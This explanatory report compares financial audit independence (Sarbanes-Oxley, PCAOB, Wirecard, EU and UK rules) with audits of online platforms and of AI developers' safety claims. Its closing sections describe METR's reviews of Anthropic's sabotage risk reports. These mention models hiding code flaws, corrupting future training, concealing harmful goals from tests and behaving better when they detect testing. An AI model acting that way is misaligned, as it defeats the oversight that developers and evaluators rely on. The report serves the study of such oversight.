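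### Rotation and cooling off

The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must each hand over to someone else after five years. A partner nearing the end of the five years has less reason to worry about keeping the client, and a successor who finds an old error has less reason to hide it. But the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely, so its interest in doing so doesn't change.

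In 2011 the PCAOB asked for comments on whether to make companies change audit firms as well. Companies and audit firms objected that a new firm would cost more and know less about the business, and in 2013 the House of Representatives voted to forbid such a rule. The PCAOB dropped the idea soon afterward.

The Act also makes people on the audit team wait a year before they take a top financial job at the client. Otherwise auditors might go easy on a company that could soon hire them, and the company would gain an executive who knew what its auditors checked. One year is short, though, and the rule wouldn't have affected Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, who joined the company from Andersen in 1991, years before he got that post.

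### New duties to the audit committee

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee, whose members may not take consulting fees from the company. The auditor must also tell the committee about any alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management, and which one it prefers. This rule would have made it harder for Andersen's lead partner on Enron to withhold some of his colleagues' reservations from the committee.

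This should make an auditor less likely to lose a client by dissenting, if the committee really decides. But distressed companies kept shopping successfully for opinions after the reforms, as described earlier, which suggests that management often still has a say.

The Act required auditors to give an opinion on internal control. This let them criticize a company without making its annual report unacceptable to the SEC, and they have done so thousands of times. Congress also made it easier to prosecute people who destroy documents. Prosecutors no longer have to show that an official proceeding was under way or about to start, which was one of the difficulties in the Andersen case.

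### Inspectors who don't depend on the client

Until 2002, big audit firms reviewed each other's work, so a firm that criticized a rival could expect criticism when it was reviewed itself. In January 2002, a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest review, by Deloitte.

PCAOB inspections replaced these reviews for public-company audits. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of each firm's audits, read the working papers and question the audit team. Someone outside the firm is now more likely to notice if an auditor accepts a weak argument from a client.

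Companies also pay for the PCAOB, which inspects auditors, but through a compulsory levy. The SEC (2026) set the levy at $306 million for 2026, of which public companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers pay the rest. The PCAOB divides the public companies' share by market value, so a company worth 0.1 percent of the total would owe about $280,000. A company can't withhold the money from an inspector it dislikes or hire a different one.

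Investors see only part of what the inspectors find. The published reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient, so a shareholder usually can't find out whether inspectors criticized the audit of a particular company. Criticisms of a firm's general quality controls also stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year, which gives firms a strong reason to fix them.

### Did auditors warn about more failing companies?

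Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama (2005), in *Recent Changes in the Association between Bankruptcies and Prior Audit Opinions*, studied 226 financially stressed US companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003. Auditors were more likely to have given these companies a going-concern warning after December 2001, when Enron went bankrupt, than before.

The economy was recovering from a recession after December 2001, which could have affected the result. The researchers therefore looked at 93 companies that went bankrupt in 1991 and 1992, during an earlier recovery. Auditors had warned fewer of those companies than in 2002 and 2003, so the economic cycle alone doesn't seem to explain the increase.

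The companies that failed after Enron might also have been in worse shape than those that failed before, in which case auditors would have warned more of them even without changing how they made decisions. To check this, Geiger and colleagues estimated how auditors had treated different kinds of company before Enron and applied that pattern to the later companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that auditors warned 45 of every 100 failing companies before Enron and 60 of every 100 afterward. If the earlier pattern would have produced warnings for 50 of every 100 later companies, the companies' worse condition explains five of the 15 extra warnings, and changes in auditors' decisions explain the other ten. The researchers found that auditors' decisions had changed.

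The increase in going-concern warnings after Enron didn't last. Feldmann and Read (2010) studied 565 companies that went bankrupt between 2000 and 2008 and found that the share that had received a warning rose sharply in 2002 and 2003, then declined. Rickling, Bitter and West (2020) report in *Going-Concern Decisions and the Global Financial Crisis* that the effect was still significant in 2004 and 2005 but had gone in 2006 and 2007. An earlier study by Nogler also found that the effect faded within four years.

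Some of the improvement may have lasted at smaller audit firms. A 2013 study by Myers and co-authors found that these firms gave more going-concern opinions from 2002 to 2006, while the biggest firms did not. But Feldmann and Read found no significant difference between large and small firms, so this is still very uncertain.

### Was it the law, the lawsuits or the economy?

It is hard to credit the Sarbanes-Oxley Act with the extra warnings, because the increase covers a period that began eight months before Congress passed the Act, and many of its rules didn't take effect until 2003 or later. By the spring of 2002, Andersen's collapse and the Enron investors' lawsuits were already giving auditors reason to worry about signing clean reports on shaky companies.

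The later decline also suggests that the law alone didn't cause the increase in warnings. By 2006, the share of failing companies with a warning was back at its old level, although partner rotation, the ban on consulting and PCAOB inspections all still applied. The rules may still have helped, since auditors might otherwise have become even less willing to warn than they were before Enron, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the rules.

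An older law provides some evidence that fear of lawsuits affects auditors' opinions. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue over misleading accounts, but didn't change who hired or paid the auditor. Studies that Rickling and colleagues review found that auditors then became less willing to give going-concern opinions. One found that the decline affected failing companies whose financial trouble was relatively mild, which is presumably where auditors have the most discretion.

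A second comparison is the financial crisis of 2008, which brought no new law on auditor independence. *The Global Financial Crisis*, a study of companies that went bankrupt between 2004 and 2010, found that auditors became significantly more likely to give a going-concern warning after the crisis began, even after allowing for other factors that affect these opinions. But companies' finances were worse, banks were refusing loans, and the PCAOB had told auditors of its concerns about going-concern reporting, so both the economy and the regulator gave auditors reason to warn more often.

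That increase faded as well. Rickling and colleagues studied 305 companies that went bankrupt after receiving audit reports between 2008 and 2014. Auditors remained more willing to warn until about the middle of 2012, two years after the end of the crisis as the study defined it. The later decline came mainly from the four biggest audit firms. Another study, which included distressed companies that survived, found that first-time warnings had returned to normal by 2010.

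Auditors seem to become stricter when lawsuits and headlines make it look risky to stay silent about a company's problems, and to relax once that risk falls. Permanent rules might slow this cycle, but the studies suggest they haven't stopped it.

### What PCAOB inspectors find

Inspections show auditors' work more directly than bankruptcies do. PCAOB inspectors found problems in 39 percent of all the audits they examined in 2024, down from nearly half the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). The rate at eight mid-sized firms averaged about half.

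The biggest firms did much better in the next round. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency at the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
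| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four, known as the Big Four, fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. The companies they audit make up about 80 percent of the US stock market by value.

A deficiency of this kind means the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or on internal control. The accounts may still be correct. For example, inspectors could criticize the garden-tool company's auditor for accepting the value of the lawnmowers without checking what they would sell for, even if the company's figure turned out to be right. The auditor didn't know the figure was right when it signed its opinion, so readers got less assurance than the report was supposed to give them.

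The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, and only some at random, so the deficiency rate among all US public-company audits is probably lower than 39 percent. Comparisons between firms are also uncertain because the numbers are small. In 2025, inspectors looked at 64 audits at each of the Big Four and found deficiencies in three of Deloitte's and eight of KPMG's.

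The recent improvement could be real. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. All six firms improved in both years, and the trend began before the PCAOB's leadership changed in the summer of 2025. But the Big Four's rate fell most steeply in the 2025 inspections, which the old leadership started and the new board published. Inspectors might have chosen easier audits or become more lenient. The published rates can't rule this out. Doing so would require inspecting the same audits under both the old and new standards.

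### Europe's stricter rules

The European Union went further than the US in 2014, after the financial crisis raised doubts about the clean opinions banks had received shortly before they needed rescuing. Its new rules applied from June 2016 to listed companies, banks and insurers.

| Rule | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for the lead partner | Five years | Seven years |
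| Time limit for the audit firm | None | Ten years, which a member state may extend to 20 if the company invites competing bids |
| Cap on fees for permitted non-audit services | None | 70 percent of the average audit fee over the previous three years |
| Wait before the lead partner can take a senior job at the client | One year | Two years |

A European-style cap would have limited Andersen's non-audit work for Enron to $17.5 million, if its $25 million audit fee had been typical of the previous three years. Andersen billed $27 million for that work. Some services that the law requires don't count toward the cap, so the real limit might have been higher.

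Firm rotation addresses the problem DeAngelo described by limiting how many years of future fees an auditor can lose by dissenting. An auditor in its ninth year can expect only one more fee, unless it wins an extension. But every change of firm repeats the expensive first year, when the new auditor knows the least about the company. Companies can also still look for an auditor that seems accommodating, because firms compete for the next contract.

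### Would these rules have caught Wirecard?

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main stock index in 2018. It reported large profits from partners in Asia, which supposedly handled card payments where Wirecard had no licence. It claimed that trustees held much of the resulting cash. EY audited the company for about a decade and gave it clean opinions up to and including the 2018 accounts.

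The Financial Times had questioned Wirecard's accounts since 2015. In October 2019, it published internal documents suggesting that some of the company's Asian sales were fictitious, and Wirecard then hired KPMG to investigate. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't confirm whether the partners' sales for 2016 to 2018 were real.

On June 18, 2020, EY refused to sign an opinion on Wirecard's 2019 accounts. It couldn't get enough evidence for €1.9 billion of cash, about a quarter of the company's total assets, and it had signs that someone had supplied false bank confirmations. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. Administrators and prosecutors concluded that the money had never existed.

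Confirming a bank balance is one of the most basic steps in an audit. The auditor normally writes to the bank and gets the reply directly, so the client can't alter it. According to the Financial Times, EY relied for several years on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held the money. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud, and the people who forged the documents certainly meant to deceive it. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients.

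The fee cap doesn't help with a failure like this, because an auditor that sells no consulting can still neglect to write to a bank. Rotating audit firms might have helped, but the ten-year limit was long enough for almost the whole fraud to take place under one auditor, and Germany allowed extensions to 20 years at the time.

Wirecard hired KPMG to test specific allegations that were already public, and within six months KPMG saw what the company's auditor had missed for years. This is often taken as evidence for rotating audit firms, but a new auditor doing a routine audit in 2016 would have had neither the allegations nor the instructions to pursue them, and might have accepted the same documents.

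EY's refusal in 2020 shows that an auditor will sometimes reject a paying client's accounts. But by then another firm had publicly reported that it couldn't verify the business, so signing would have been very risky. Like Andersen in the autumn of 2001, EY became strict after outsiders had raised the alarm.

In 2021, Germany abolished the extensions that had let audit firms stay beyond ten years. It also cut the lead partner's limit to five years and made auditors liable for larger damages.

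### The fight over the PCAOB

US politicians have recently tried to cut back audit regulation. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the SEC could do the job without a separate, well-paid board. Opponents replied that the SEC had no comparable inspection staff and would take years to build one. The provision failed because the Senate parliamentarian advised that it didn't belong in a budget bill.

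The SEC can reshape the PCAOB without Congress, because it appoints the board's members, approves its budget and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can dismiss members without giving a reason. It has used this power under presidents of both parties. It removed the PCAOB's chair in 2021, and in July 2025 the next chair, Erica Williams, resigned after the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked her to.

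In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair of the PCAOB, along with three other new members (SEC, 2026). Logothetis had spent 40 years at EY and retired in 2019. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows up to two accountants on the board, and one of them can be chair only after at least five years out of practice. Such a chair knows how audits work, but may be more sympathetic to the firms' complaints.

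The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4 percent in 2026, to $362.1 million, and the SEC cut the chair's pay by 52 percent. Atkins called the levy a tax on public companies and said the cut didn't diminish the board's mission. The PCAOB has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), about 12 percent less than in 2025. The SEC must also approve it.

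The new board also wants to change how it inspects firms. It has asked for comments on paying more attention to a firm's quality controls (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026), and in June Logothetis set out plans to revamp the inspection program (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). Good controls should improve every audit a firm does, whereas inspectors can read the papers for only a few dozen. But reviewing individual audits lets inspectors see whether a partner gave in to a client, and a firm with excellent written procedures may still let an important client overrule them, as Andersen did.

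At the same time, the board proposed withdrawing some of the quality-control rules that its predecessors adopted in 2024. One would have required the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their controls (Corso (2026), in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August the PCAOB announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

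### The SEC's proposals

Auditors of US public companies must follow two sets of independence rules, one from the SEC and one from the PCAOB. A senior SEC official wants the PCAOB to scrap its rules, arguing that the two sets overlap and sometimes conflict, according to Business Report's *The SEC may make audits less complicated*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal article. The SEC plans to start with informal guidance and may change the rules later. Simpler rules could let a company choose among more audit firms, since fewer would have a disqualifying conflict. Critics fear the change would also remove useful safeguards. The SEC hasn't yet made a formal proposal, and the effects would depend largely on which of the PCAOB's restrictions it kept.

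In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from the auditor's opinion on internal control. Generally, only companies that have at least $2 billion of shares in public hands and have been public for at least five years would need one. About 81 percent of reporting companies would be exempt, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, but they account for only about 6.5 percent of the market's publicly held shares. Many of them are already exempt.

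The exemption would spare small companies an expensive opinion, and most investors' money would still be in companies that have one. But smaller companies are much more likely to have weak controls, and the newly exempt ones would no longer need an auditor to check their managers' assessment of those controls. The proposal would therefore probably reduce the number of adverse control opinions, which are among the few negative opinions that US auditors give fairly often.

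### Britain abandons its reforms

The British government first promised audit reform in 2018, after Carillion collapsed. Its bill would have replaced the Financial Reporting Council with a stronger regulator, put more large private companies under stricter audit rules and reduced the Big Four's dominance (Grogan-Fenn, *Regulation Regression*, 2026). Successive governments delayed it, and lobbying led them to drop or weaken several of the main proposals, including tougher liability for directors (Accountancy Vanmorgen, *Britse regering schrapt langverwachte hervorming accountancy*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

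In January 2026 the government dropped the bill. The minister responsible wrote that it would have been beneficial but raised companies' costs, that audits had improved considerably since 2018, and that Parliament was short of time. Investor groups, internal auditors and the accountants' own professional body all objected. A coalition of them warned that the decision would undermine efforts to prevent more avoidable failures, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*.

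The improvement in audits may make new rules unnecessary, but it may also have happened because firms have spent years expecting tougher regulation. The American evidence suggests that the caution auditors show after a scandal fades over time. A week before the decision, the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, had urged ministers to legislate in "peacetime" instead of waiting for another collapse.

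City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to ‘avoid’ costs on firms* reports that the government still intends to put the FRC on a full statutory footing, which Moriarty said would address gaps in its powers to gather information. By September, ministers were promising different reforms, meant to make corporate reporting cheaper (Prickett, 2026, *U.K. promises corporate reporting reforms will slash compliance costs*).

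## How do outside assessors of technology companies state a negative verdict?

The European Union requires the largest online platforms to pay for a yearly audit, which results in a grade of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Most platforms get a negative, and after the first round nearly all of them kept the auditor that gave it. Assessors of AI developers' safety claims have no shared scale like this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has developed its own way of stating a verdict in its reviews of three reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time, but it also listed what it thought was wrong with the argument.

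### Three grades for online platforms

The audits are part of the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on illegal and harmful material online. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search, have the most duties under it. They must, for example, handle users' complaints, publish clear terms and assess the risks they pose to children and elections.

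Article 37 of the law, which the compliance firm Prighter reprints in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, makes each company hire an auditor at its own expense at least once a year. Its independence rules resemble those for financial auditors:

- The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to for 12 months afterward.
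- The same auditor can't do these audits for more than ten years in a row.
- The fee can't depend on the result.

The company chooses the auditor and checks for itself whether the auditor is independent. It can hire the firm that audits its accounts, which then has two sets of fees to lose. However, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (European Commission, 2024) requires the auditor to attach its contract with the company to the audit report. Financial auditors don't normally publish their contracts.

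The auditor grades each duty separately, and needs reasonable assurance for any of the three grades:

| Grade | The auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor comments on the benchmarks it used or suggests improvements that don't affect the conclusion |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

An auditor who can't reach a conclusion must explain why. The regulation doesn't name this outcome, but auditors use the accounting term "disclaimer of opinion."

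"Positive with comments" is closer to a clean opinion with a critical audit matter than to a qualified opinion. The Commission holds that the comments should not concern compliance itself. An auditor who finds a material breach must therefore give a negative, whether the company was slow to answer some complaints or ignored the duty altogether. The auditor sets a materiality threshold for each duty, so if the threshold allows one late answer in 100, for instance, a platform that is late once in 1,000 can still get a positive.

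### One failure makes the whole opinion negative

The auditor then combines its conclusions into an overall opinion. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If none is negative but at least one is "positive with comments", the overall opinion is also "positive with comments".

Suppose a platform has 80 duties and a 98 percent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all 80, and so avoiding a negative opinion, is 0.98 to the 80th power, or about 20 percent. A very compliant platform would therefore fail about four years in five and get the same overall grade as a platform that broke half the rules. A financial auditor could give the first platform a qualified opinion and the second an adverse one.

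The negative grade was meant to do without the accounting distinction between qualified and adverse opinions, but some people who use the system seem to want that distinction and have put it back. In YouTube's first audit report, published by Google (2024), management's own list of duties has a category called "Partial compliance (negative – except for)". Compact's *From regulation to reality* describes the negative reports of the first round as containing "adverse and qualified opinions".

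### What the company has to do next

A report that isn't fully positive must include recommendations and a timetable for complying. The company then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report" that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken to fix the breach. According to the summary of the rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, companies must publish the audit report three months after the audit is completed.

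A negative opinion doesn't itself bring a penalty. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, but only after establishing the breach through its own investigation. The SEC, by contrast, treats a US company's annual report as deficient as soon as the auditor qualifies its opinion on the accounts.

### How often do platforms fail?

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the first two rounds. KPMG gives percentages for the first round, from which the counts below follow:

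| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 19 | 23 |

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every service except Wikipedia had at least one negative conclusion in 2024, which would make 18 failures instead of 16. The two extra failures are presumably the services whose auditors gave no overall opinion.

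In 2025 auditors gave the only positive opinion to the pornography site Stripchat and the only "positive with comments" to Snapchat. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. The duty platforms failed most often was to tell people promptly what had happened to a complaint about illegal content and how they could challenge the decision, for which auditors gave 43 percent of the services a negative conclusion.

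These rates are far higher than those for US companies' accounts, although the platforms also choose and pay their auditors. A negative opinion may do a platform less harm, which may explain much of the difference. If almost every competitor has one and no penalty follows automatically, a platform has little reason to fight its auditor over a complaint it handled late. New legal duties are also easy to breach, and a platform can't go back and change how it handled last year's complaints, while a company can correct its accounts before the auditor signs.

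The share of individual duties that received a negative conclusion fell from 11 percent in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025, while the share that received a positive one rose from 72 to 79 percent. KPMG, itself one of the main DSA auditors, describes this as a steady improvement. However, its percentages add up to 100 without a category for duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor declines to judge a duty that an earlier auditor had marked negative, as happened at X (formerly Twitter), the negative rate falls even if the platform has changed nothing.

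### X changes its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one in the 2024 round of DSA audits to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health and fundamental rights. According to Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, FTI found, for instance, that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system and advertising affected these risks. X claimed to have separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but didn't produce the assessment.

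X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties. It argued that the Commission was already investigating it, that the duties were still unclear, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second audit. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, and graded everything it did judge "positive" or "positive with comments".

This looks like opinion shopping, and Albert suggests that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of audit firms that had advised its members to withhold their opinions where the Commission was investigating. But X may have had other reasons, such as price. European rules for financial auditors also require companies to change firms from time to time.

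Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and the shopping site AliExpress changed auditors for the second. Both had received negative conclusions, but so had 16 others that kept their auditors. Auditors evidently don't lose clients over a negative conclusion about a complaint form. Criticizing how a company assesses its effect on society may be riskier, but only FTI did this, and one case can't establish a pattern. FTI still gets work from other platforms. In the third round it audited AliExpress and Pornhub, and criticized both.

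BDO gave X an overall negative opinion in 2025 even though none of its conclusions on individual duties was negative. According to KPMG, BDO's reason was the number of open investigations. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion. Under the regulation, an overall negative opinion requires a negative conclusion on at least one duty, so Facebook's auditor seems to have followed the rules more closely. A reader comparing the two would wrongly think X's auditor was harsher.

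### Can an investigation excuse the auditor from judging?

In the first round, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including the main ones on systemic risk. It argued that the Commission might have significant evidence that EY hadn't seen. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's duties.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds no legal basis for this. Article 37 lets an auditor explain why it couldn't audit something, but Facebook hadn't withheld anything, and EY itself wrote that the company had cooperated fully. Confidentiality doesn't justify it either, because a company can remove sensitive passages from the published version. Albert suspects that the auditors mainly feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

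In financial auditing, an undecided lawsuit against the client doesn't excuse the auditor from giving an opinion. The platform auditors could reply that their situation is more like a scope limitation, because the Commission's evidence already exists and is being kept from them. But every auditor works without some evidence that outsiders hold. FTI reached conclusions about X while the Commission was investigating the same duties, so the missing evidence can't have made conclusions impossible.

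The practice also leaves the duties that regulators worry about most without an auditor's opinion, and investigations can take years. The Commission has not formally objected. In the third round, auditors again declined to judge many of these duties, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). KPMG gave no conclusion on how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte left out seven areas at the fashion retailer Shein. Some companies had not published their reports by December 1, so a full count for 2026 wasn't yet possible.

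Some auditors that did reach a conclusion were blunt. FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running, rejecting its reasons for not checking every visitor's age. FTI also concluded that AliExpress, which had rated the risk of fraud on its site "very low", had not shown that its measures against illegal and counterfeit goods were effective enough.

### Who decides what compliance means?

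The law uses words such as "timely" and "frequently", which someone has to define before an auditor can apply them. The Commission's regulation tells auditors to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses. Facebook's benchmark for a "timely" decision on a complaint, for example, is 72 hours. Facebook treats a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the user for 24 hours.

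Holznagel found no instance in which EY had given its own reading of the law or called Facebook's reading inadequate. The reason is in the attached contract, in which EY and Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed that EY would not provide opinions on legal interpretation. A positive conclusion may therefore mean only that the company met a standard it had set for itself. Holznagel argues that auditors should interpret the law themselves, even if they disagree with each other. That would make the grades harder to compare, but the regulation already has a grade for such disagreements, "positive with comments", in which an auditor can include its remarks on a benchmark.

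In a general section of its report on YouTube, EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the service's algorithms. KPMG and Deloitte used similar language elsewhere. YouTube's algorithms decide which videos people see, so the statement greatly limits the positive conclusions that follow. A financial auditor must put the reasons for a disclaimer right beside it, where readers are less likely to miss them.

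### ChatGPT joins the system

OpenAI's ChatGPT will soon get one of these grades. On August 31, 2026, the Commission classed it as a very large search engine because it can search the web when it answers a question. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the independent audits will cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users.

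Erkul Dayanc (2026) reported in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act* that OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply. Under the Commission's regulation, the first audited period starts four months after a company learns of its new status, and the auditor has a year from then to finish. The first graded opinion on ChatGPT may therefore not be ready until about the end of 2027.

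It will cover OpenAI's duties under the DSA, such as assessing how the service affects elections and users' mental health. There is no official grade for separate questions such as whether a model might sabotage its developer's safety research.

### How METR words its disagreements

In October 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, though not negligible, risk of sabotage. Sabotage here meant a model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by hiding a flaw in computer code or corrupting the training of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) divides this argument into 16 claims. For each claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had explained its evidence, whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed with the claim.

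METR then listed its objections and graded each by how much it mattered to Anthropic's main conclusion:

| Grade | Effect on the main conclusion | Rough equivalent in an audit of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change it | Immaterial error |
| Significant issue | Creates real uncertainty about a claim, but doesn't affect the main conclusion | Material but not pervasive misstatement |
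| Critical issue | Likely to affect it | Material and pervasive misstatement |

The comparison with accounting doesn't hold in the middle row. A financial auditor who finds an uncorrected material misstatement can't give a clean opinion. METR, however, can list several significant issues and still write that it agrees, so a reader who stops at the word "agree" will miss them.

METR used nearly the same form for Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Its ratings for the two reports were:

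| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims rated | 16 | 15 |
| Agree | 14 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant issue | 5 | 7 |

METR again agreed with the main conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide harmful goals from Anthropic's tests. One reason was that a model may behave better than usual when it notices it is being tested. METR also objected that Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees to show the limits of the model's abilities.

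METR used neither "disagree" nor "critical issue" in either set of ratings. Two reports from one company are too few to show whether the models were low-risk or METR was reluctant to use its harshest words about a developer that had given METR access to its files.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the proof

METR gave its sharpest verdict in May 2026. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this".

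Anthropic had relied on another employee survey, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the company's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field of research since its release.

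METR tells the reader both that the risk is probably low and that Anthropic failed to show it. A financial auditor couldn't give this verdict. If a company's own records don't support its profit figure, the auditor has to look for evidence elsewhere. If it finds enough, it issues a clean opinion that doesn't mention the poor records, though a US auditor may criticize them in its separate opinion on internal control. Anthropic's failure to show that the risk is low matters for the next, more capable model, because a weak method that happened to give the right answer this time could give a wrong one later.

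The verdict is also easy to quote selectively. A company could truthfully announce that METR agrees with its conclusion, and leave out the rest.

### What Anthropic blacked out

Anthropic gave METR the full text of its sabotage reports but removed some passages from the versions it published. METR then stated publicly whether the removals were justified. This matters because outside readers can't tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or an embarrassing test result. METR asked what kind of information Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the public's interest in knowing outweighed Anthropic's interest in secrecy, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements.

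In the first report, Anthropic had removed details of how it trained its models and how they differed from one another. METR accepted this but recommended adding a summary of the evidence that had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between models, which Anthropic did. The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions. METR broadly accepted them, but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage. It found the label "public safety reasons" incomplete for another because operational security was also involved.

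These statements cover only what Anthropic removed from the reports. Anthropic also privately gave METR information that had never been in the reports, and METR did not assess whether that information should have been public too.

### Keeping the first verdict visible

When a company corrects its accounts before the auditor signs, readers never learn what the auditor objected to. METR's first review of Anthropic had partly the same effect. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. Anthropic revised its report before publication, which left nine minor and three significant issues. METR disclosed these totals in a footnote, so readers could see that the argument had improved but not everything that had been wrong with it.

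In 2026 METR began publishing two reviews of each report, one of the text it first received and one of the revised text. For the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions separately and recommended that readers use the review of the February version. It did the same in May. Anthropic still has a reason to fix mistakes, since the second review will record the improvement, but fixing them can't erase the original criticism.

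METR also marks objections that it dropped or downgraded after private discussion with Anthropic. It originally found a significant issue in Anthropic's evidence on whether its training might reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic then shared more results, including that its automated check had failed to run on 4 percent of the training tasks and that staff had looked over those tasks themselves. METR reduced the issue to minor. In another case it withdrew an objection entirely because of an explanation that it didn't publish, so readers have to trust that it had good reason to.

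### What METR depends on

METR has said that it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so unlike an auditor, it has no fee to lose. But it depends on Anthropic for access. For the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal critique. No law required this, and Anthropic could be less forthcoming with a reviewer it came to regard as unfair. For METR, *q* in the calculation at the start would be the future value of Anthropic's cooperation instead of a client's fees.

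Anthropic also controls some of the evidence. For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm assumptions on which METR's conclusions would depend. METR published the questions but was "currently unable to publish" the answers. METR could still publish severe criticisms, as it did in the May review.

### Grading the audit instead of the result

Other work on AI auditing has concentrated on how well the assessor did its job. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access to the model and openness about its methods. A verdict reached under these conditions deserves some trust, but the standard does not specify how the evaluator should word it.

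In January 2026 Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous checking meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels describe how deep an audit went, not what it found. A year-long audit inside one company that finds serious problems would have a higher level than a two-week audit of another that finds none, so a reader who mistook the level for a verdict would trust the company with the serious problems.

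Financial auditing has little need for such assurance levels, because every full audit aims for reasonable assurance. AI evaluations vary so much that a reader needs to know both how hard the auditor looked and what it found. For the findings, the report template that Brundage and co-authors propose has a space for "any reservations". An auditor could use that space for anything from a spelling mistake in the developer's report to a belief that the model is too dangerous to release.

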